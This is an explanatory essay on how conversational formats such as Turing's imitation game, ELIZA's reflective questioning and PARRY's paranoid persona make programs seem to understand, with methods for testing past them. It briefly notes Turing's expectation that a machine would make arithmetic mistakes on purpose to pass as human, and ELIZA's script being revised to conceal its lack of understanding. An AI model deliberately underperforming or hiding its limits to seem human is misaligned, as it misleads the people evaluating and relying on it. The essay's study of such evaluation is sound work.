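# Conversational Formats That Make Systems Appear to Understand, and How to Test Around Them

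## What a conversation can show about understanding

The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is a text conversation in which a human interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. It remains the best-known attempt to learn from a machine's talk whether the machine thinks or understands. All such attempts are difficult because some conversational formats require very little of the person answering. A conversational format is the set of roles, topic, tone and rules that determine which replies are acceptable. A witness in court has to answer the question, but a therapist may turn it back on the person who asked, a small child may not know the answer, and someone telling jokes need not make sense. A masking format is a conversational format in which a system that does not understand can give replies that look acceptable.

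### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set out to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something more precise, based on a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman, so that voice and appearance play no part, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing set neither a duration for the game nor a number of games, though some later writers treat his forecast as a pass mark. Scholars still disagree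 about how to score the game.

In a three-party Turing test, the interrogator compares two witnesses, one human and one machine, side by side. In a two-party test, the interrogator judges one witness alone. Turing also described a version of the two-party test in a 1952 BBC discussion, quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007). A jury questions a hidden witness, who is sometimes a man, so that the jurors cannot safely say "It must be a machine" every time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give two reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the witnesses is human. They report the result as a win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, which would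 be 50 per cent if interrogators guessed at random.

The answers to Turing's specimen questions differ a good deal as evidence of understanding. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Plenty of people would say that, and so would a program that had only detected the word "sonnet". Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness waits thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended that error, he expected a well-programmed machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game can therefore reward a worse answer because it seems more human.

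To test understanding itself, Turing pointed to the oral examination, or *viva voce*, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". It is the imitation game without the human competitor. In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the witness objects that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

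Each of those questions slightly changes the one before it, so the answer has to change too. Testers can use this to define one sense of "understanding", in which a system understands a subject if its replies depend on what the questioner said and stay right when the questioner changes the question or follows it up.

### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

Philosophers dispute whether any amount of such behaviour is enough to show understanding. Shieber describes two camps. One, which includes John Searle, thinks of intelligence as being like a cold. A schoolboy can fake the symptoms without having a cold, because a cold requires a germ. The other camp, which includes Daniel Dennett, thinks of intelligence as being like fluency in Italian. Nobody can fake an hour of conversation in perfect Italian, because being able to converse that way is what fluency means.

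The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains what Shieber considers the strongest argument against behavioural tests. A person can type only finitely many things in an hour, so a huge team with unlimited time and money could list every typed conversation of that length and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine using this list finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and prints the fourth. It would converse sensibly for an hour on any topic. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought up every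 clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's machine would pass the *viva*, so it would understand by the testable definition. This is a real drawback of the definition. Anyone who agrees with Block will think the definition covers only the outward part of understanding.

Behaviourists, who hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving in the right ways, have some replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes two for those who believe that passing the test logically guarantees intelligence. They can deny that the machine is logically possible, or they can accept that it has some intelligence because it processes information, however inefficiently, to produce its behaviour.

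Shieber grants that the machine is logically possible but asks how big it would have to be. The table must hold a reply to everything the interrogator might type, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous estimate. English carries about one bit per character, so conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would fill that capacity. People can say that many words in under a minute. Even if the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would be around 800 words, well under five minutes of talk.

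Block had anticipated this objection, estimating 10^1500 strings for an hour's test, and replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Good conversation does not logically entail intelligence, but no machine that anyone will ever test could sustain good, unrestricted conversation by looking up the answers. A tester can therefore rule out a giant lookup table, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not rule out every other sort of mere simulation.

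Shieber's calculation depends on the test being unrestricted, so that the interrogator may ask anything. Block suggests several ways to make the machine smaller. The test could use only the 850 words of Basic English. The programmers could imitate "an intelligent Robinson Crusoe" who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Real people also misread questions, get bored, ramble and complain about the test, so a machine that only had to match them might need just a modest table and some conversational tricks. These shortcuts are conversational formats, or parts of them. Each question a format rules out and each weak reply it accepts shrinks the table, and with enough of both, an ordinary program can hold what is left.

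Restricting the topics also makes it unreliable to infer a general ability from a sample of conversation. Shieber explains the inference with a dartboard. If somebody throws a hundred darts at random and 75 land in the red, the red region probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a system responds sensibly in 75 of 100 tests, and the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, the chance that it can cope with less than half of them is about 1 in 500. The calculation doesn't hold if the questioner keeps to topics that the programmers prepared, which is like aiming every dart at the red. Shieber calls that a "cooked demo". Somebody who only reads the transcript can't tell it from a fair test.

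### A rule for weighing replies

Conversation can therefore provide weaker or stronger evidence of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing as proposing that success in the game should raise confidence that the machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and the human witness, and the number of separate games. A passed test or a single reply supports understanding only to the extent that a system without understanding would be unlikely to produce it.

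Statisticians write the comparison as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the reply from a system that understands divided by its probability from a system that does not:

odds of understanding after the reply = odds before × P(reply if it understands) ÷ P(reply if it does not)

When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reply doesn't change the odds, however charming it is. The numbers in this table are illustrative rather than measured.

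| | Acceptable reply, with understanding | Acceptable reply, without | Effect of one acceptable reply on the odds | Effect of one unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excusing format | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | × 0.5 |
| Demanding question | 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 0.11 |

Ten acceptable replies in the excusing format, if independent, multiply the odds that the system understands by (0.95 ÷ 0.90)^10, or about 1.7. An interrogator who began at even odds would then put the probability of understanding at roughly 63 per cent. A single good answer to the demanding question would raise that probability from 50 to 90 per cent, as much as about 41 acceptable replies in the excusing format.

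Even a factor of 1.7 is probably too high, because the replies are seldom independent. A program will reuse a trick that works, so the tenth success adds little evidence to the first. In the extreme case, one trick produces all ten replies, so they count as one and change the odds by a factor of 1.06.

The last column matters as much to a designer. A failure on the demanding question divides the odds that the system understands by nine. In the excusing format, a bad reply only halves them, and bad replies are rare, so such a test can rarely provide much evidence against understanding either. The main concern is the 90 per cent in the third column, which a tester can measure by giving the same test to a control system that everyone agrees does not understand.

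### How a format lowers the ratio

A conversational format can excuse a system's failure to answer questions that have right and wrong answers. It does this by giving the system an evasive persona, an assumed character whose age, illness, origin or mood accounts for missing or odd answers. Block's Crusoe cannot know the news, and PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, could respond to a question with suspicion. A system that understands nothing then does nearly as well as one that understands a great deal, because "I don't know" is in character for both.

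In some conversational formats, almost no reply is wrong because the conversation sets no standard for one. In Block's example, an interrogator types "Let's see you talk nonsense", which makes nonsense a sensible answer. Banter and small talk are almost as permissive. Nearly any remark about the weekend can follow another, and an odd one may seem witty.

Finally, a system can appear to understand because the human supplies the content. Sometimes people do this while asking questions. ELIZA, a 1966 program that played a psychotherapist, mostly turned people's own statements back on them, and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to small movements by his questioners. Sometimes people add the content when they read the reply. The tendency to read understanding into simple programs that talk is called the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter's definition, reproduced in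 SUNY Oswego's *Reading Assignment*, is a susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words.

The illusion of understanding is most secure when the program has little room to go wrong. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on digital media, draws that lesson from an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which a supposed counsellor answered people's personal questions with only yes or no, in a random order set beforehand. The subjects made sense of the answers anyway, and the severe limits on the exchange kept the illusion from breaking down. Interrogators in a Turing test, by contrast, are on their guard because they know that a machine may be answering. Block observes that people who set out to explore what ELIZA could do were seldom fooled for long.

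The strongest language models of late 2026 have real competence in many areas, including programming and mathematics, and a sceptic who treats them as larger ELIZAs will misjudge them badly. The doubts raised here concern how much a particular test shows, and they don't imply that machines understand nothing. A masking format hides ability about as well as it hides the lack of it. If a model is playing a bored teenager who hates poetry, for example, its replies don't show whether it could have explained what is wrong with a winter's day.

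## Reflective questioning: how ELIZA made users supply the content

Reflective questioning means responding to people by repeating their own words as a question or prompt. The best-known program to use it is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) gives the rules in enough detail for a reader to work out many of the program's replies by hand. Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program's inner workings, "its magic crumbles away", and he wanted that to happen to ELIZA.

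### How ELIZA produces a reply

ELIZA finds a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around it and copies one of the pieces into a ready-made reply. The keywords, patterns and replies are stored in a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist. Such therapists, who follow the psychologist Carl Rogers, mostly reflect what clients say and avoid directing them.

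In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me." The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary. As it reads, it finds the keyword "my", swaps the pronouns to make "your mother takes care of you", and finds a tag that puts "mother" in a class called family.

It then tries the patterns that belong to "my", in order. The first is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. This pattern fits, and it splits the sentence into five parts:

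| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | any words | YOUR | any words | a family word | any words |
| Sentence | none | your | none | mother | takes care of you |

This pattern has four replies, which ELIZA uses in rotation. The user has already mentioned her mother once, so ELIZA has already given the first reply, "Tell me more about your family". The second is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so ELIZA types "Who else in your family takes care of you", which sounds like a therapist following up on what she said. When the user answers "My father", ELIZA gives the third reply, "Your father". When she later says that her father is afraid of everybody, it gives the fourth, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father".

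If a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. "Like" has a rank of 10 and "my" a rank of 2, so "You are like my father in some ways" produces "What resemblance do you see" instead of another remark about the family. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who say that everybody laughed at them usually have somebody specific in mind. The highest rank in the script, 50, belongs to "computer" and "machine", which a suspicious user is quite likely to mention. The script treats the subject as another of the user's worries, with replies such as "Do computers worry you".

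When the program finds no keyword, it prints either a neutral prompt such as "Please go on" or a sentence from a small memory. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, the program stores a reworded copy of the user's sentence, and it may print the oldest copy later, depending on an internal counter. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types the word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". This is probably the most perceptive-looking line in the exchange, because it connects two things that the user had not connected. But "bullies" was not in the dictionary, so the program used a sentence it had saved twelve turns earlier.

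### Inputs that break the rules

The sample conversation contains no obvious failures, but one is easy to produce by changing a sentence slightly, as Turing's examiner did with the summer's day. When the user says that she is depressed, ELIZA replies "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The pattern behind this reply matches "you are", then any number of words, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The words in between can include "not", so anyone who follows the published script by hand will find that "I am not depressed" produces the same reply.

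The family rule handles bad news no better. If the user had typed "My mother died last week" instead of "My mother takes care of me", the same steps would have produced "Who else in your family died last week". To test whether the program kept track of the conversation, a user might have typed "Who did I say takes care of me". That sentence fits none of the special patterns for "I", so the script defaults to "You say" followed by the whole input with its pronouns swapped, producing "You say who did you say takes care of you".

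ELIZA answers some inputs ungrammatically. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe getting an early version of the original program to run again. When they typed "your foot itches", it replied "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". The input "you are 999 today" crashes it because of a fault in how it handles numbers.

By copying the user's words, ELIZA meets half of the testable definition of understanding. Its replies depend on what the user said, at least in that changing the input often changes the output. A user who changed "mother" to "father" and saw the reply change too might count that in the program's favour. But the replies don't stay right, and a user has to say something slightly awkward to find that out.

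Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a subject can "draw valid conclusions" from what it is told, not whether it can keep a conversation going. He gave the example of a man who says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife. A better program should tentatively infer that the man is widowed or divorced, though he might be confused. ELIZA could not do this because it kept only a few sentences containing "my".

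### Why a psychiatrist

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing without seeming odd. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. This meant that Weizenbaum did not have to store explicit information about the world in the program.

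The patient makes that assumption without any help from the program. Weizenbaum pointed out that speakers also credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, all of which they supply themselves. He thought people would eventually give up the illusion if the excuses they had to make for the replies became too elaborate, and a good format delays that point.

ELIZA worked best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. This instruction prepared them to excuse vague questions, but a transcript would not show that. Anyone judging a conversational test should therefore read the participants' instructions as well as what they typed.

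Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and surviving drafts of the script show how he worked on this. Hay (2024), a programmer who has studied the original code, compared two early drafts with the published version. In what appears to be the earlier draft, the keyword "what" has three replies. In the next it has nine, including "What answer would please you most", and Weizenbaum had added "how" and "when" as keywords that lead to the same list. A user who types "What is the capital of France" gets a reply such as "Why do you ask". Factual questions are an obvious way to expose the program, and the revised script had more ways to turn them back to the user.

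Weizenbaum recognised that if a program hides its misunderstandings, users have no reason to correct it, so it cannot collect the information it lacks. He wanted a later version of ELIZA to show where its knowledge ended. Evaluators likewise learn more from a system that signals confusion than from one that replies "Please go on".

### How people reacted

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He didn't say how many subjects there were or how many were hard to convince.

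In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which grew partly out of his alarm at how people had received ELIZA. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested automated therapy programs, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand natural language.

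These reactions are weaker evidence than they may seem that people thought the program understood them. Only the third is plainly an error about what the program could do. Someone may want privacy while writing a diary without thinking that the diary understands, and a therapist might think a program could be useful even if it understood nothing. The stories do show that people were willing to confide in a very simple program, which disturbed Weizenbaum.

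Weizenbaum's conclusion in 1976 was mainly moral. He argued that artificial intelligence might be possible, but that people should never let computers make important decisions because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. This argument is independent of whether ELIZA or any other machine understands what people say. Someone could accept it while believing that a machine had passed every test of comprehension.

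### What the recovered code changed

For decades, hardly anyone who used "ELIZA" was using Weizenbaum's program, which he wrote in a language called MAD-SLIP. Soon after the 1966 paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm BBN, wrote a close copy in Lisp, which spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed a short BASIC version, from which people made hundreds of others. Lane and colleagues say this history led many people to believe, mistakenly, that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in Lisp. The original code went unseen until 2021, when Jeff Shrager, who wrote the BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT.

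The restorers got the program running on 21 December 2024, on software that imitates the original IBM computer. They had to write a few missing functions and fix a one-character error, but they report that 96 per cent of the running code is unchanged from what they found. With the published script, the program reproduced the famous conversation except in two places, where the script used features that this early version lacked. This is good evidence that the published replies came from the rules and that Weizenbaum hadn't improved them by hand. It is weaker evidence of how typical the conversation was, since he was free to choose one that went well.

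The code also explains an oddity in the transcript. When the user says that ELIZA is not very aggressive, "but I think you don't want me to notice that", ELIZA asks what makes her think it is not very aggressive. It ignores the more interesting second half because the program cuts off its input at the word "but", though a reader could take the omission for tact. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) found this rule in the recovered code. The paper mentions only commas and full stops as places where the program cuts off its input.

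ELIZA was a general system for running scripts, and DOCTOR was one of those scripts. Berry and colleagues document at least five versions of ELIZA, along with scripts for teaching mathematics, for psychiatric research and for discussing a poet's work. The restored program also has a teaching mode that lets users change its rules during a conversation, though the 1966 paper barely mentions this mode. Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum did not intend ELIZA as a chatbot.

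None of this makes DOCTOR better at understanding, but it means results obtained with "ELIZA" may come from programs with quite different rules. A tester who uses one should name the program and script.

### Language models as counsellors

A present-day counselling chatbot can do far more than rearrange a sentence. It can name a feeling the user only implied, acknowledge both sides of a quarrel and suggest what to try next. But warmth and validation are acceptable replies to almost any personal problem, so an evaluator may approve of them without checking whether they fit the particular case.

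*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 13 mental health professionals, most with a background in couple therapy. Each professional wrote replies to nine of 18 short descriptions of a couple's problem. Their colleagues voted for the best human reply to each, and the researchers chose the best of ChatGPT's. In March 2024, a panel of 830 people in the United States read the 18 problems, each with one randomly assigned reply. They guessed who had written each reply and rated it.

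The panel did little better than chance at telling the therapists' replies from ChatGPT's. It judged 56.1 per cent of the therapists' replies to be human, and 48.8 per cent of ChatGPT's. A verdict of "human" therefore multiplied the odds that a therapist had written the reply by only about 1.15. Results varied a lot between problems, and for one of them two-thirds of readers thought the therapist's reply came from ChatGPT.

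The panel also preferred ChatGPT's replies, which scored 27.7 on average against 26.1 for the therapists'. Hatch and colleagues describe the difference as large in statistical terms, but it is 1.6 points on a scale from 5 to 35. Replies that readers believed were human averaged 29.5, while those they believed were ChatGPT's averaged 23.8, a much bigger gap. Perhaps believing that a reply came from ChatGPT lowered its rating, or perhaps readers assumed that a reply they disliked must have come from a machine. The researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, so it isn't possible to tell from these data which explanation is right.

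One of the five things the panel rated was whether the reply "understands the speaker". A high score reflects a reader's impression of a single message and doesn't show comprehension. The imaginary couples never responded, and nobody changed a detail to see whether the reply would change. The researchers' instructions to ChatGPT included a sample problem in which one partner seems depressed and the other dismisses it. A tester could swap the two partners, or add that the partner who seems depressed is grieving, and see whether the advice still fits.

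The instructions may also have helped ChatGPT to sound right. They listed the qualities of good therapy that the panel would look for in the replies, as the therapists' briefing also did in outline. The model was to recognise and validate both partners' emotions and, where established methods fell short, to fall back on "support, validation, unconditional positive regard". This is sensible advice for a counsellor, but it also provides a default for hard cases, rather like ELIZA's "Please go on". A reader who sees only the finished reply may not be able to tell whether the model is using that default because the case calls for it or because it has nothing better to say.

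Length probably also played a part. ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. The researchers used software to score how "connecting" and "empathic" the replies were. ChatGPT's scored higher on both, but neither difference remained reliable after they adjusted for length and the kinds of words used. This analysis is rather imprecise because it covered only 36 replies.

Hatch and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five relationship therapists assessed a whole session without being told that an AI had conducted it. They rated it highly on 12 therapeutic skills, and only two guessed that the therapist was an AI. This is somewhat better evidence, because the AI had more chances to go wrong and its replies had to stay coherent over a session. But the study had only five assessors and one session, and the outcome was again a rating.

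The 2025 paper used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. The study was a reasonably good measure of how people received the replies.

### Help without understanding

Supporters of these programs can reply that a program does not need to understand users to help them. Rogerian counselling assumes that clients can often work out their own problems if somebody listens with empathy and does not judge them. Putting a worry into words may help a person see it more clearly, and a question such as "What would it mean to you if you got some help" could be useful whether a person or a program asks it.

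*Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, a controlled study with older adults, compared ELIZA with MYLO, a self-help program that looks for key terms in what people type and asks questions about them. The researchers gave both programs the same layout so that participants would judge only the conversation. If people leave such a trial with less distress or a clearer plan, the program has helped them.

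That is a finding about the users, and it can be true even of a program that responds to "I am not depressed" with condolences. To find out whether the program understood, a tester has to change the facts and see what happens to its replies. The two questions need separate measurements, and a good result on one shouldn't count towards the other.

The benefit of a reply does depend on understanding when a misunderstanding could hurt someone. A reflective reply may do no harm to a person who is thinking aloud about a quarrel. But if the person mentions suicide indirectly, the counsellor has to notice, and "Tell me more about that" may not be enough. Hatch and colleagues themselves warn that generated responses could be harmful if a model fails to assess suicide risk in a client with suicidal thoughts. An average benefit across ordinary conversations is weak evidence about such cases, because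 the sample may include hardly any of them.

### Recognising the format in a transcript

The easiest thing to check is usually who asks the questions. In ELIZA's sample conversation, the user takes fifteen turns and asks nothing. Eleven of ELIZA's fifteen replies are questions, two repeat her words, one asks for more about her family and one expresses sympathy. If a user asks something and the system responds with a question about their motives, the evaluator should mark the user's question as unanswered, even if the reply would seem natural from a therapist.

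Another sign is how much of the specific content the user introduced. ELIZA's replies in that conversation contain thirteen nouns, counting repeats. Six of them (46 per cent) came from the user: "boyfriend" and "father" twice each, and "help" and "care" once each. Five others ("way", "example", "resemblance", "mind" and "fact") belong to stock phrases that would fit almost any conversation. Without those five, the user supplied six of the eight nouns, or 75 per cent. The other two are both "family", which the script attached to the word "mother" in advance. An evaluator should therefore remove stock words before calculating the user's share. A high share doesn't prove that the system understands nothing, since a skilled human therapist might well produce one too.

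This count works less well on language models, which add many words of their own. In the couple therapy study, ChatGPT used about two and a half times as many nouns as the therapists. The evaluator can check whether the added material is specific to the user, for example by shuffling the replies from several conversations and asking a reader who has seen only the users' messages to match them up. If the reader can't, the replies were too general to show that the system had understood any of the users. If the match depends on a few repeated names and phrases, the evaluator should remove them and repeat the test.

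## The paranoid patient: what PARRY's tests with psychiatrists measured

ELIZA played the therapist, who can get through an interview by asking questions. A patient has to answer them, so a program playing the patient needs something else to explain its poor replies. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and a small group at Stanford built PARRY around 1970 to play a paranoid patient, whose poor replies could be put down to paranoia. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, the computer scientist Ed Feigenbaum had introduced Colby to Weizenbaum when Colby was turning to computers for insight into neurotic behaviour.

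Colby intended PARRY as a theory of paranoia in the form of a working program, and his group ran careful experiments to see how well it matched real patients. One experiment included a control program known not to understand, and the results of that experiment are more useful to testers now than PARRY itself.

### How PARRY chose a reply

PARRY's character was a 28-year-old single man who worked in a post office and bet on horses. He had beaten up a bookmaker over an unpaid bet, and it later occurred to him that the bookmaker might have friends in the underworld. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) proposes the theory behind the program, which is that a paranoid person searches everything other people say for malevolence, defined as an intention to humiliate, control or physically harm.

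PARRY therefore classed each input as malevolent, benevolent or neutral by looking for certain words and phrases. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) gives "You are mentally ill" (humiliation), "You belong in a hospital" (control) and "Does the Mafia know you are here?" (physical threat) as examples of malevolent inputs. "I would like to help you" was benevolent, and any input that fitted neither category was neutral.

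The result changed three numbers, called fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. Humiliation or control raised anger, a threat raised fear, and a rise in either also raised mistrust. For fear and anger, the size of the rise depended on how much of the scale was left:

new level = old level + percentage rise × (20 − old level)

An insult worth 30 per cent, for example, would raise anger from 0 to 6, but only from 10 to 13. After each exchange, anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. A tactless question could therefore affect PARRY's tone for many turns, so the patient seemed to remember the offence.

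PARRY then selected a reply from lists of prewritten sentences, based on the input, the topic and the three levels. If anger was high, it might print "Do you know what you are doing?" If fear was high, it printed replies that questioned the interviewer's motives or refused to discuss the subject, and at extreme levels it printed "Bye" and ended the interview. When anger and fear were both low, it searched for an answer in a small store of facts about the clerk. It also had a chain of eight topics leading towards the Mafia, with prepared remarks on each, so talk of horse races could lead to bookmakers, then gangsters, then the Mafia.

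When PARRY recognised nothing in the input, it could ask what the interviewer meant, stay on the topic or start a new one. If one of the eight topics was under discussion, it printed the next prepared remark on that topic. In one demonstration, PARRY had just said that the bookmaker might use underworld friends to get even. The interviewer asked, "And did he get even with you?" PARRY replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." Colby and colleagues explain that the program could not interpret the question and printed the next remark in the sequence, though the reply sounds like a frightened man's way of saying yes. In another interview, when fear and mistrust were already high, the interviewer remarked, "That is OK with me." PARRY found nothing it recognised and answered, "That means to me you are in with the others."

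PARRY's designers wrote that unrecognised sentences are less of a problem for a model with a "one-track-mind", because returning to its obsession looks like the rigidity of a paranoid patient. Shieber later called this sort of move "PARRY's finesse". The designers also held that a paranoid person scanning for threats tends to ignore the context of a threatening word, which a keyword-matching program does anyway. The theory of the illness and the program's poor understanding of English therefore led to many of the same replies, and a reader of the transcript can't tell which of them produced a given line.

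### How psychiatrists explained the odd replies

Before any formal test, 23 of 25 psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY judged it paranoid. The other two thought it was brain-damaged because it had trouble with language. They had noticed the program's real fault, but in a psychiatric interview it was natural to explain that fault with another diagnosis.

Colby, Hilf and colleagues then ran a more careful comparison, reported in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971). Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype, half of them starting with the patient. Colby's group told the psychiatrists that they would interview hospitalised patients and that the teletype was there to remove tone of voice and gesture. None of them knew that the group had built a simulated patient, though some suspected that the computer was doing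 more than passing on messages. After each reply, they rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient was overall, and gave their reasons aloud for a tape recorder.

One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied with a line about nobody having any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist called this a non sequitur, then suggested that the patient had become "so defensive about the underworld" that he had decided not to answer directly. Earlier in the same interview, the psychiatrist had typed "How do you mean?" and PARRY had replied "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist commented on the tape that the question "didn't work too well". Another psychiatrist, who interviewed a milder version of PARRY, described it as a "terse, guarded guy".

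The most telling comment came partway through an interview with a real patient. The psychiatrist said that, in contrast to the previous patient, this one's answer had "a certain amount of appropriateness". Each psychiatrist interviewed only two patients, so the previous one must have been PARRY. The psychiatrist had noticed the difference in comprehension although nobody had mentioned a program. But the form covered only paranoia, and the psychiatrist rated the answer a 3, the lowest score in that excerpt.

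Another 33 psychiatrists read transcripts of the interviews and rated them in the same way. Of all 41 psychiatrists, 20 rated the patient more paranoid, 15 rated PARRY more paranoid and six rated them equally paranoid. Colby and colleagues took this near balance as support for PARRY being a good simulation. But the test used two versions of PARRY, a strong one with delusions about the Mafia and a weak one without, and the figures look different when split by version.

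| Version of PARRY | PARRY more paranoid | Tie | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

Neither version matched the patients. One was rated too paranoid and the other not paranoid enough, and these differences balance out only when the ratings are combined. Colby's settings did change the ratings in the intended direction. The 33 readers also rated interviews with patients who were not paranoid, almost always at zero, so they weren't rating everyone interviewed by teletype as paranoid. But a stock of paranoid sentences may sound paranoid whatever the question was, and this test could not show whether PARRY's replies were related to the questions.

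The conditions were also somewhat uneven. Sylvia Weber, one of the programmers, corrected the spelling in the psychiatrists' questions before PARRY received them, but nobody did this for the patients. There were also very few patients. The 1971 report counts four, one of whom took part four times, which would make seven interviews rather than eight if the others took part once each. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter by Colby, counts three, one of whom took part six times, which would make eight. If the later count is right, most of the judges were comparing PARRY with the same man.

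### Which one is the machine?

Colby's group saw little value in asking people to pick out the machine, and did it partly to satisfy curious colleagues in artificial intelligence. They sent 100 psychiatrists pairs of transcripts from the eight interviews, one with PARRY and one with a patient, and told them that one of the two was a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) picked correctly. The group then repeated the test with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, in case knowing about computers helped. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 per cent) were right. Both results are close to chance, although with only 41 replies, the true rate for psychiatrists could have been from about 36 to 67 per cent.

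Colby's experiment differed from the Turing test, although people sometimes cite these figures as the first time a program passed it. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine and can ask anything. In Colby's experiment, the psychiatrists who asked the questions did not know about the program, and the readers who knew about it could not ask any.

The group arranged it this way deliberately because they had found that judges who know about a program try to catch it out and stop asking about the subject being studied. This made sense for studying paranoia, but it also meant that PARRY faced almost none of the questions most likely to expose it. Colby and Hilf wrote in 1972 that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who did the interviewing themselves, and conceded that the 1971 model "would not pass such a stringent test".

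Even without such questions, the two published transcripts differ noticeably. In one, the psychiatrist tells the patient that it is nice to have reassuring parents. The patient asks what "reassuring" means, and the psychiatrist explains that when parents say not to worry, it might help a person to be less upset. The patient takes up this explanation and disputes it, answering that when his parents told him not to worry, he "got threatened more and more". In the other transcript, the psychiatrist asks PARRY whether other people at the hospital get on its nerves, and PARRY says, "I shouldn't have come here." A disturbed patient could have said that, but it doesn't answer the question.

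### The version that ignored the questions

The group then built RANDOM-PARRY, which printed PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Colby and Hilf (1973) report in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* that two psychiatrists interviewed the program. The group paired the transcripts with interviews of patients and sent them to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who said which was the machine, 34 (49 per cent) were right.

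In the most important result of the series, psychiatrists mistook PARRY for the patient 49 per cent of the time (20 of 41) and RANDOM-PARRY 51 per cent of the time (35 of 69). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, so when a psychiatrist took PARRY for the patient, that was no evidence that PARRY's replies depended on the questions. *Validation* states that when a random model "passes a test, it strongly suggests the test is weak".

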